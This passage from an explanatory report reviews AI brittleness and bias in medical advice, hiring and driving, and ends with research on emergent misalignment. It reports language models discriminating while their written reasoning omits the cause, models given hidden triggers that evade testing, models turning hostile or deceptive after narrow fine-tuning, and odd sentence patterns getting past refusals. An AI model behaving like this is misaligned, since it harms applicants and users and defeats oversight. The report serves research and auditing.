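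The researchers then kept only the cases in which the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same after the change. The models still lost between 1.3 points (MedGemma-27B) and 14.2 points (DeepSeek-R1-32B), with GPT-4o losing 3.6. The doctors' stability on these cases results from how the researchers selected them, but the models' losses are good evidence that the models respond to wording that doctors disregard. MedGemma's small loss is less impressive because it was the least accurate model before the changes.

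Changing the patient's gender allows a comparison without this selection. Swapping or removing the gender lowered the doctors' scores by at most 2.4 points on any of the three questions. Llama-3.3-70B lost 2.2 points on average, GPT-4o lost 3.4 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 15.0.

This time, most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than doctors did, and the changes often made this worse. The brittleness therefore appeared again in a second experiment, but the tendency to withhold care did not. That tendency may depend on the models or on how the researchers asked the question. An unnecessary visit is usually less dangerous than a missed one, though it takes up time that other patients need.

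### Hiring instructions that stopped working

Developers often try to prevent discrimination by telling a model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still works under realistic conditions. They made copies of 111 real CVs of people in information technology that differed only in name and pronouns, such as Tamika Williams (she/her) and Todd Baker (he/him). Each model decided whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fairness.

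In the simple version, the prompt contained little else. In the realistic version, the researchers added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows the gaps in interview rates for Meta, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means the model favoured Black candidates over White ones, or women over men.

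| Model | Race, simple | Race, realistic | Gender, simple | Gender, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interview 10.8 percentage points more often than White candidates with the same CV, even when an instruction explicitly forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups.

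The researchers suspected that the models were responding to Meta's statements about diversity, but deleting those statements left the gaps about as large. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

Part of the explanation may be that the realistic prompts made the models stricter. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test and 40% in the realistic one. A small preference changes few decisions when nearly everyone passes. If being Black raises the log-odds of an interview by 0.4, a candidate with a 95% chance rises to 96.6%, while one with a 50% chance rises to 59.9%. The simple test could therefore have hidden an existing preference. But strictness can't explain everything, because Gemini accepted only about 80% of candidates in the simple test. At that rate, the same preference would have produced a gap of more than 5 percentage points,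 but the observed gap was 0.5.

As with Amazon's hiring tool, removing names would not have solved the problem. When the researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to CVs without names, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B favoured alumni of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over alumni of Georgetown and Emory by 7.6 points.

### Reasons that never mentioned race or gender

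Asking the model for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision reduced the race gaps for Meta to between 0 and 4 points. The gaps grew again, to between 5 and 8 points, when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks searched this reasoning for mentions of race or gender, first by keyword and then with GPT-4o, and found none. They also found none in Claude Sonnet 4's longer reasoning about 63 CVs for which its decision changed when the name changed.

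In one example, the model described both Williams's and Baker's CVs as showing about 20 years of experience, mostly in government or the military, in a format that could be more polished. It then wrote that Williams's skills were transferable and recommended an interview, but wrote that the same background might not put Baker in the top tier and rejected him. Either answer would look reasonable to a recruiter who read it alone. Written reasoning is therefore an unreliable check on discrimination, because the problem shows only when the two answers are compared.

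### Moving an attribute to a neutral value

Since the instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to change how the model processes race and gender internally. Their method, affine concept editing, modifies a layer's activations, the list of numbers the layer outputs for each piece of text. It assumes that an attribute such as race corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers.

To find the direction, the researchers gave the model short invented scenarios, about hiring or credit for example, that differed in the race of the person described. They averaged the activations for each group, giving m₁ for White people and m₂ for Black people. They then took the difference and divided each number in it by s, its usual spread:

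d = (m₁ − m₂) / (s + 0.0001).

The small constant prevents division by zero. Rescaling d to length 1 gives the direction u. The neutral value b is the midpoint between the two groups along this direction:

b = ½ (m₁ · u + m₂ · u).

When the model later reads a CV, a program changes every activation h, in every layer, to

h′ = h − (h · u − b) u.

This moves the activation to the neutral value along u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Suppose the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), and both numbers have the same spread. Then u is (1, 0) and b is 2. Activations of (2.8, 5) for one candidate and (1.2, 5) for another both become (2, 5), so the rest of the model receives the same input for both. The researchers did the same for gender and applied both corrections together.

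A simpler method sets the value along u to zero, which would give (0, 5). But zero may be far from the values the model normally produces. In early trials, this method left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The correction requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on the four open models. The table gives the results for the realistic Meta prompts. "Knowledge" is the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

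| Model | Race gap after | Gender gap after | Knowledge | Candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.6 | 2.4 | −0.1 | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.2 | 0.7 | −3.7 | 53.5% → 67.0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 79.6% → 79.3% |

The correction also reduced the college gaps to about 2 points or less, now in favour of Georgetown and Emory. This suggests that the gaps came at least partly from associations with race. The researchers had found the direction for race in texts unrelated to these colleges, so removing it should have made little difference if the models had been responding only to the colleges' prestige or location.

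### What the correction misses

The averages make the remaining gaps look smaller than they are, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Under one instruction, the corrected Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points, and under another it favoured men by 3.2. The gap for each instruction is also based on only about 220 pairs of decisions, so one changed decision moves it by nearly half a point.

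The correction also changed how many candidates the models accepted. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 percentage points, and Mistral's fell by 6.8. An employer would have to check whether the corrected model still chose suitable people, which the experiment did not measure.

The method removes only information along the chosen directions. Other information about race may remain, as in the chest X-ray models, and a language model's later layers might still use it. Also, if the directions for race and gender are not at right angles, correcting both at once leaves each slightly off its neutral value.

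Developers must also know which attributes to look for. Karvonen and Marks corrected for two races and two genders, so a preference based on age, disability or religion could remain. In medicine, removing the influence of a patient's sex from every decision could do harm, because some diagnoses depend on sex.

### Answering from sentence structure

Neither experiment explains why a model responds to style. One possible reason is that models learn to use a sentence's grammatical pattern as a shortcut to the answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" The model gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern but no meaning.

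To study this under controlled conditions, the researchers further trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 examples of facts. Each subject had its own sentence pattern, so facts about countries always came in one pattern and facts about musical or literary genres in another. The largest model then completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40% in the pattern of a different subject. When key words were replaced with their opposites, accuracy was still 93%. With random words, it fell to 13%, so the model still made some use of meaning.

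Shaib and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in existing models by asking them to label short texts as positive, negative or neutral. When the researchers reworded the instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o got 69% right in familiar patterns and 36% in unfamiliar ones. OLMo-2-7B fell from 85% to 48%, while Llama-4-Maverick stayed at 33%. These figures are less convincing than the controlled experiment because the researchers counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, so part of the difference comes from how they chose the patterns. They also do not know whether GPT-4o was trained on this data, and they did not test reasoning models.

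If medical models have learned a similar shortcut, people who phrase their questions unusually, such as those writing in a second language, could get worse advice. Nobody has yet shown that such a shortcut caused the changes in advice to patients. The shortcut is known to affect safety, since unfamiliar sentence patterns made some models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse.

### Whether newer models do better

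*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) provides the best evidence that hiring gaps have shrunk. It tested 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. The later models showed either no clear gap or one in the opposite direction, up to 3.01 points for Black names and 5.80 for women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender, but GLM-5.1, another newer model, favoured Black names by 1.60 points.

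Names can change many decisions even when the gap between groups is small because, as with the medical advice, flips in opposite directions cancel out in the gap. Llama-3.1-8B made different decisions for the two names in 3,643 pairs (15.2%), five times its gap of 3.01 points. Even the most stable of the later models did so in 2.3% of pairs. An applicant may therefore lose an interview because of a name even if the model favours neither group on average.

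Gao and colleagues also used a short prompt without any description of company culture, the kind of test that Karvonen and Marks found misleading. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to repeating the earlier experiment. It used the same collection of CVs and tested seven models that wrote out their reasoning. A language model proposed attributes that might matter, and a program then tested each attribute on pairs of applications that differed in it. The program kept an attribute only if the written reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

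They found such gaps for gender in five of the seven models and for race in five, again in favour of women and Black candidates. The gaps were 3 to 5 points, compared with 6 to 12 in the earlier work. The smaller gaps are not clear evidence of progress, because some of the models were the same and asking for reasoning had already reduced the gaps in 2025. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute unusually often, in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

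The method also uncovered preferences that nobody had specified in advance. As with the patient messages, writing style affected the decision. Two Gemma models had loan approval rates 3 to 4 percentage points higher when the application had a formal tone, and they usually did not give this as a reason.

In other settings the preference is reversed. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied to Recruitment*, changed the job advertisement instead of the CV and tested six small open models. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates, even when the job title stayed the same. The gender result is harder to interpret because the job titles changed along with the wording. *Gender Bias in LLM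 Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, also suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on the wording of the task and job description.

The effects have therefore shrunk in some simple hiring tests, but there is no comparable evidence that they have shrunk for realistic prompts or medical advice. *Sense and Sensitivity* appeared in September 2026 but tested older models, and Gao and colleagues gave no company description to the newest models they compared. Better models may well be more stable, though *Humanity's First Exam* found that even the leading models of late 2026 were brittle.

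Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all of the largest American companies use, must face claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. The claims are unproven, and most of the gaps in these experiments run in the opposite direction. An employer cannot rely on a published test to establish whether its own screening discriminates, because changing the job advertisement or company description can change who gets an interview. It would have to run paired applications through its own prompts, and repeat the test whenever the prompt or the model changes.

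## The 2018 Uber test car that kept reclassifying a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had tampered with the scene, unlike in the experiments with altered stop signs. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its label for her and discarded her movement history each time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

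### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and predicted its path. The car was doing about 44 mph in the right-hand lane when Herzberg began to cross from the left, away from any crosswalk.

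| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
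| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, and it predicted a collision that it could not avoid within its braking limits. It sounded an alarm at 0.2 seconds, and the human operator took the wheel at 0.02 seconds. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and had slowed only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

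### How a changing label hid her movement

The simplest way to predict where something will be in h seconds is to assume that it keeps moving as before:

p(t + h) = p(t) + h · [p(t) − p(t − d)] / d.

Here p(t) is its position now and p(t − d) is its position d seconds ago. Suppose a person is 15 feet from the car's path and has walked 5 feet towards it in the last second. The formula predicts that they will reach the path in three seconds. Without the earlier position, the car cannot calculate their speed.

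Uber's software used a more complicated method that also needed an object's earlier positions, but it stopped using them whenever the object's label changed. It then relied on a goal that came with the new label, such as expecting a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The software did not predict from any of these labels that Herzberg would cross the road.

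Even when the label stayed the same between 4.2 and 3.9 seconds, giving the software a short history of her positions, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle would. The correct label would not by itself have supplied the right goal, because the software did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It might have predicted the crossing from her movement, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, which it never did.

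According to the NTSB's analysis, the software could identify pedestrians but did not assign them the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. That would be a fault in path prediction, which engineers could correct without changing the classifier. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* (2019) instead reported that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk.

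### Why the car did not brake

Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could build up by at most 5 m/s² per second. Reaching that limit therefore took at least 7/5 = 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds were left before impact.

When an emergency called for harder braking than this, the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software braked as hard as it was allowed to only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe.

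The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off whenever the test software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the results. The same model of car either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

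### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The last glance began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

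The NTSB also found that people are very bad at watching for failures in an automated system, especially one that rarely fails. Uber had made this harder by removing the second person from its test cars about five months earlier. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The company had no safety division. It trained its operators to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, but the software it tested was not designed to account for them. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine.

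The website Visual Expert objects that the NTSB left the driving software itself out of the contributing factors. The NTSB did criticise Uber in its findings for failing to manage the software's known limitations, so the disagreement is mainly about emphasis. But a reader who saw only the probable cause could conclude that the only fix needed was a more attentive operator.

### An explanation from logs

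According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber gave investigators a summary of the car's data and, at their request, a playback of the sensor recordings. The investigators used these to build a timeline, which they compared with the rules for path prediction and braking. They did not need an attribution map because the software had recorded its labels, predicted paths and plans in terms people could read.

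This explanation showed what needed to be fixed. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking even when a collision was unavoidable, and let braking build up four times as fast. It also left Volvo's system on and put a second person back in the car. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber limited it to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

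Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of the software. In this simulation, the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This suggests that the new version would have prevented the crash, but it does not show which change would have made the difference. The classifier gave the right label this time, so the simulation did not test whether the car could now cope when the label kept changing. A better intervention test would have replayed the data through the old software after changing only the rule about earlier positions.

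The investigators also depended on Uber for most of their evidence. They could check the car's recorded speed against Volvo's separate recorders, but those didn't store the labels that the car's software gave the pedestrian.

### What is known about the role of deep learning

There is limited evidence that the crash illustrates the dangers of neural networks, although it is often used as an example. The NTSB's final report refers in general terms to "machine learning", and neither document describes the model that chose the labels. It may well have been a neural network, since these were a standard tool for recognising objects by 2018. According to the logs, its labels were unstable. The rule that turned this instability into a failure to predict Herzberg's path was a design decision, and engineers could have found it by reading the software's specification.

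It is also unclear whether the labels were brittle, meaning that they changed for no good reason. The sensor readings changed as the car approached, and a person pushing a bicycle does not fit neatly into any of the four categories.

A network-level explanation could have helped show why the labels changed. An attribution map might have shown whether the "bicycle" label depended on the wheels, and investigators could have tested this by erasing the bicycle from the recorded data and rerunning the classifier. The answer might have helped them identify other people at risk, such as someone pushing a wheelchair or a pram.

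But a map explains one output of one model, and the decisive error here occurred between outputs, when another part of the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. Engineers who looked only at maps might have added more pictures of people with bicycles to the training data, which would have left the car dangerous to anyone else whose label kept changing. For a system with several parts, it therefore makes sense to start with a log of what each part passed to the next, and to examine the network if the log suggests that the error arose there. This would be harder with a single network that turned camera images directly into steering commands, because it might produce no readable labels or predicted paths to record.

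### Whether detectors miss some people more often

Uber's sensors detected Herzberg early, but a car cannot predict the path of someone it has not detected. Several studies have tested whether pedestrian detectors miss some groups more often than others, and the evidence that they do is much stronger for children than for people with darker skin.

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested eight detectors on BDD100K, a collection of American street scenes. A detector draws a box around each person it finds, and the researchers compared it with a box drawn by hand:

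overlap = (area inside both boxes) / (area inside at least one box).

When the researchers required an overlap of at least 0.75, average precision was 67.1% for people with lighter skin and 55.9% for people with darker skin. When they required only 0.5, it was 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around people with darker skin. Georgia Tech, the researchers' university, announced that the models were nearly 5 percent "less likely to detect" darker-skinned pedestrians. That figure matches the gap in an average over many thresholds, which is not a detection rate.

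Even the gap in box accuracy is uncertain, because the test images contained only 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin. Wilson and colleagues calculated that confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 people with lighter skin and 4,000 with darker skin. However, the gap persisted across all eight detectors and after the researchers excluded people who were partly hidden.

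In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets. They measured the miss rate, the share of people a detector fails to find, using the looser overlap threshold. The table gives averages over the detectors, and its skin tone figures come from BDD100K alone.

| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
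| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% | 23.8% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% | 43.9% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% | 21.5% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% | 30.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% | 29.7% |

The detectors missed people with darker skin no more often than people with lighter skin, which agrees with Wilson and colleagues' result at the same threshold. Three of the eight missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. The detectors missed women more often than men only at night.

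Every detector missed children much more often than adults. Even Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate, missed 26.1% of children but 5.2% of adults. The datasets contained only 591 children, but the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they are small and take up fewer pixels. Researchers could test this by comparing children with adults who are farther away and so appear the same size. If the detectors missed both equally often, children would still be in danger, but the remedy would be sharper cameras or better detection of small objects, and adding more pictures of children might help little.

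Other gaps between groups may come from the scenes in which people appear. *ICON²* (Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared New York neighbourhoods and found that a detector was better at finding pedestrians in low-income areas (38.6% average precision) than in high-income ones (29.7%). It ranked occlusion, where something partly hides the person, as the most likely confounder. An auditor who ignored this might wrongly conclude that the detector favoured poorer people.

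These studies tested publicly available detectors on single photographs. A driverless car typically combines many images with other sensors, so a miss rate of 26% does not mean it would miss a quarter of all children. The studies also did not measure how often a person's label changes from moment to moment, the problem that mattered in Tempe. An auditor could measure this for each group using recorded drives.

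### Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses

A more recent failure also puts children at risk. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Alphabet's driverless taxi company Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around such a bus.

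Waymo responded with a software update and a recall. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the defect could cause a car to pass a school bus after slowing down or stopping. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating all affected cars on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December.

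The update does not appear to have solved the problem. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

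These counts do not show that violations became more frequent, since the period after the update lasted almost a year and schools now had a reason to look for them. Waymo says it has received no citations involving school buses since March 2026. The cars may have improved, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a car can break the rule without receiving a citation.

The cars first slowed or stopped, which suggests that they often detected the bus and went wrong in a later decision, as in Tempe. But investigators cannot tell from the counts whether the software misread the bus's signals or recognised them and drove on anyway. NHTSA is investigating what caused the later incidents and whether the remedy was adequate. To answer both questions, investigators would need logs like those from Tempe and a replay of the recorded incidents through the updated software.

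## Training on insecure code that made a language model hostile in general

A language model has no readable log like the one used to explain the Tempe crash, and its faults can appear on subjects its developers weren't working on. In early 2025, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and found that it had also started giving hostile answers on other subjects. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour on many subjects after training on one narrow task. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments. Researchers at OpenAI later linked the behaviour to particular features inside the model.

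### Six thousand examples of bad code

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on new examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any comment or warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. But its answers to harmless questions unrelated to programming also included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and illegal advice.

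To measure this, the researchers had another copy of GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for agreement with human values. They discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for values. On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50% after the same training. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports almost no effect in GPT-4o-mini and very little in GPT-3.5.

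The eight questions make the behaviour look more common than it was, because the researchers picked them for their interesting answers. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code with a request that explained why the user wanted it, such as for teaching. Neither kind of training produced similar hostility. The second comparison is more informative because the code was identical, and it led the researchers to suggest that the hostility depends on the intent the examples imply. Giving someone code with a security flaw is malicious if the flaw is hidden from them, but helpful if they asked for it to teach a class.

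### What tests of the trained skill would miss

According to the supplement, the researchers knew of nobody who had predicted this behaviour. The training examples contained no opinions about humanity and no violent advice, so it was natural to expect that the model would write insecure code but otherwise behave as before.

A developer who tested the model only on more programming requests, as the usual held-out test set would, would have seen nothing wrong, because the model handled them as it had been trained to. A standard safety test might also have missed the problem, because the model still refused most openly harmful requests. The researchers also fine-tuned other models to stop refusing. Unlike this model, those complied with harmful requests, but they did not become broadly hostile.

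The behaviour also depended on the form of the question. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed normal in ordinary conversation. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word, so anyone testing them without knowing the trigger would have missed the problem.

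Small changes to a question can greatly change how hostile the model's answers are. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) added one or a few random tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the eight questions. The additions barely affected the meaning, but the hostility score for the same question varied by an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. A test with only a handful of questions can therefore overstate or understate a model's hostility.

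### How a sparse autoencoder splits activations into features

To find a cause, the OpenAI researchers examined the model's activations. A single number in a layer's activations is hard to interpret, partly because superposition makes features overlap. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that tries to separate them. It describes an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

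h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here d_k is the direction of feature k, a_k is its nonnegative strength, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the network so that the sum comes close to h while nearly all the strengths are 0. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), b is zero, and h is (1.2, 1.6). The first two directions could reproduce h with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, but the third can do it alone with a strength of 2, so a well-trained sparse autoencoder would use that one. Real dictionaries are much larger. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used one for Llama-3.1-8B that has about 131,000 features, 32 times the number of values in the activation, and allows only 64 to be active at once.

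People name the sparse autoencoder's features by reading the texts on which each feature is most active. Szegedy and colleagues' work with random directions showed that this method can be misleading, so a name needs support from an intervention test.

### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that the problem was not specific to code. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance also made it broadly misaligned. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions and calculated, for every feature,

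change = average strength after fine-tuning − average strength before.

From the features that had risen most, they selected 1,000 and tested each by steering. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model is writing:

h′ = h + α · d_k.

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. The researchers limited α so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening these features made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

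The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It was also active on prompts that try to get around a model's safety rules by giving it a role to play. The change in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models in their collection from the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features were linked to sarcasm, including one that was active on long passages of deliberately bad advice.

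Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes the model more likely to imitate characters who would give such answers, because this reduces the training error. Those characters also do other harmful things, so the change spreads to unrelated subjects.

A simplified calculation shows how this could explain why code with requested flaws had a different effect. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that it should imitate a malicious programmer rather than a helpful one, and that a malicious programmer is 50 times as likely to hide a flaw in the code. One example of a hidden flaw raises the odds to 50 to 99, a probability of 34%, and a second raises them to 2,500 to 99, or 96%. If the user asked for flawed code to use in a class, both programmers would write it, so the odds would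 stay the same. Training does not carry out this calculation, but it could have a similar effect.

When the researchers rewarded a version of OpenAI's o3-mini for writing insecure code, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". This is further evidence, but weaker than the steering tests, because written reasoning can leave out what drives a decision, as the hiring experiments showed.

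### An early warning and a cheap repair

The toxic persona feature became more active before the models' answers showed misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained models on correct and incorrect examples mixed in different proportions. Misalignment became visible when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already clearly more active with 5% bad data, when the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming problems, which scored 0% on the same test but had become more deceptive.

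Repairing the model took little training. After 6,000 examples of insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5%.

The repair may have been incomplete, since some kinds of misbehaviour did not return to their original level on a wider set of tests. The model repaired with health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the advice may mainly have stopped the bad behaviour from spreading beyond code.

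Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that editing a model's weights after training, in a way meant to erase the directions responsible for misalignment, left the model just as easy to push back into misaligned behaviour as before. A low misalignment score therefore does not show that a repair has removed the cause.

### One shared direction or several

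If fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model already knows, separate training runs should change the model in similar ways. Nadaf compared three versions of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model: one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. The activations of all three had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for randomly altered versions.

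*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for shared components in three versions of a smaller Qwen model. It ranked the attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text, by how much they contributed to the misaligned behaviour. Three of the top five heads were in the same places in all three versions.

Li and colleagues found that this similarity breaks down when the training data have a different form. In the open model Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04, which means they were unrelated. The researchers then removed each direction in turn from the model trained on medical advice:

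| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| The one from the insecure-code model | 15.28% |

A developer who used a direction found in one model to repair another could therefore make it worse.

This result seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that one feature was active in all their misaligned models, including those trained on code. The two teams used different models and methods. Li and colleagues compared average activations, which may combine hostility with other effects of training, such as a tendency to answer in code. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate such effects. Running one on Li and colleagues' models would show whether those models share a feature that comparing averages missed.

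### Whether the persona explains the behaviour

The steering tests show that the persona features can cause misaligned answers, rather than merely correlate with them. But a feature could have this effect without being the reason that training on insecure code produced such answers.

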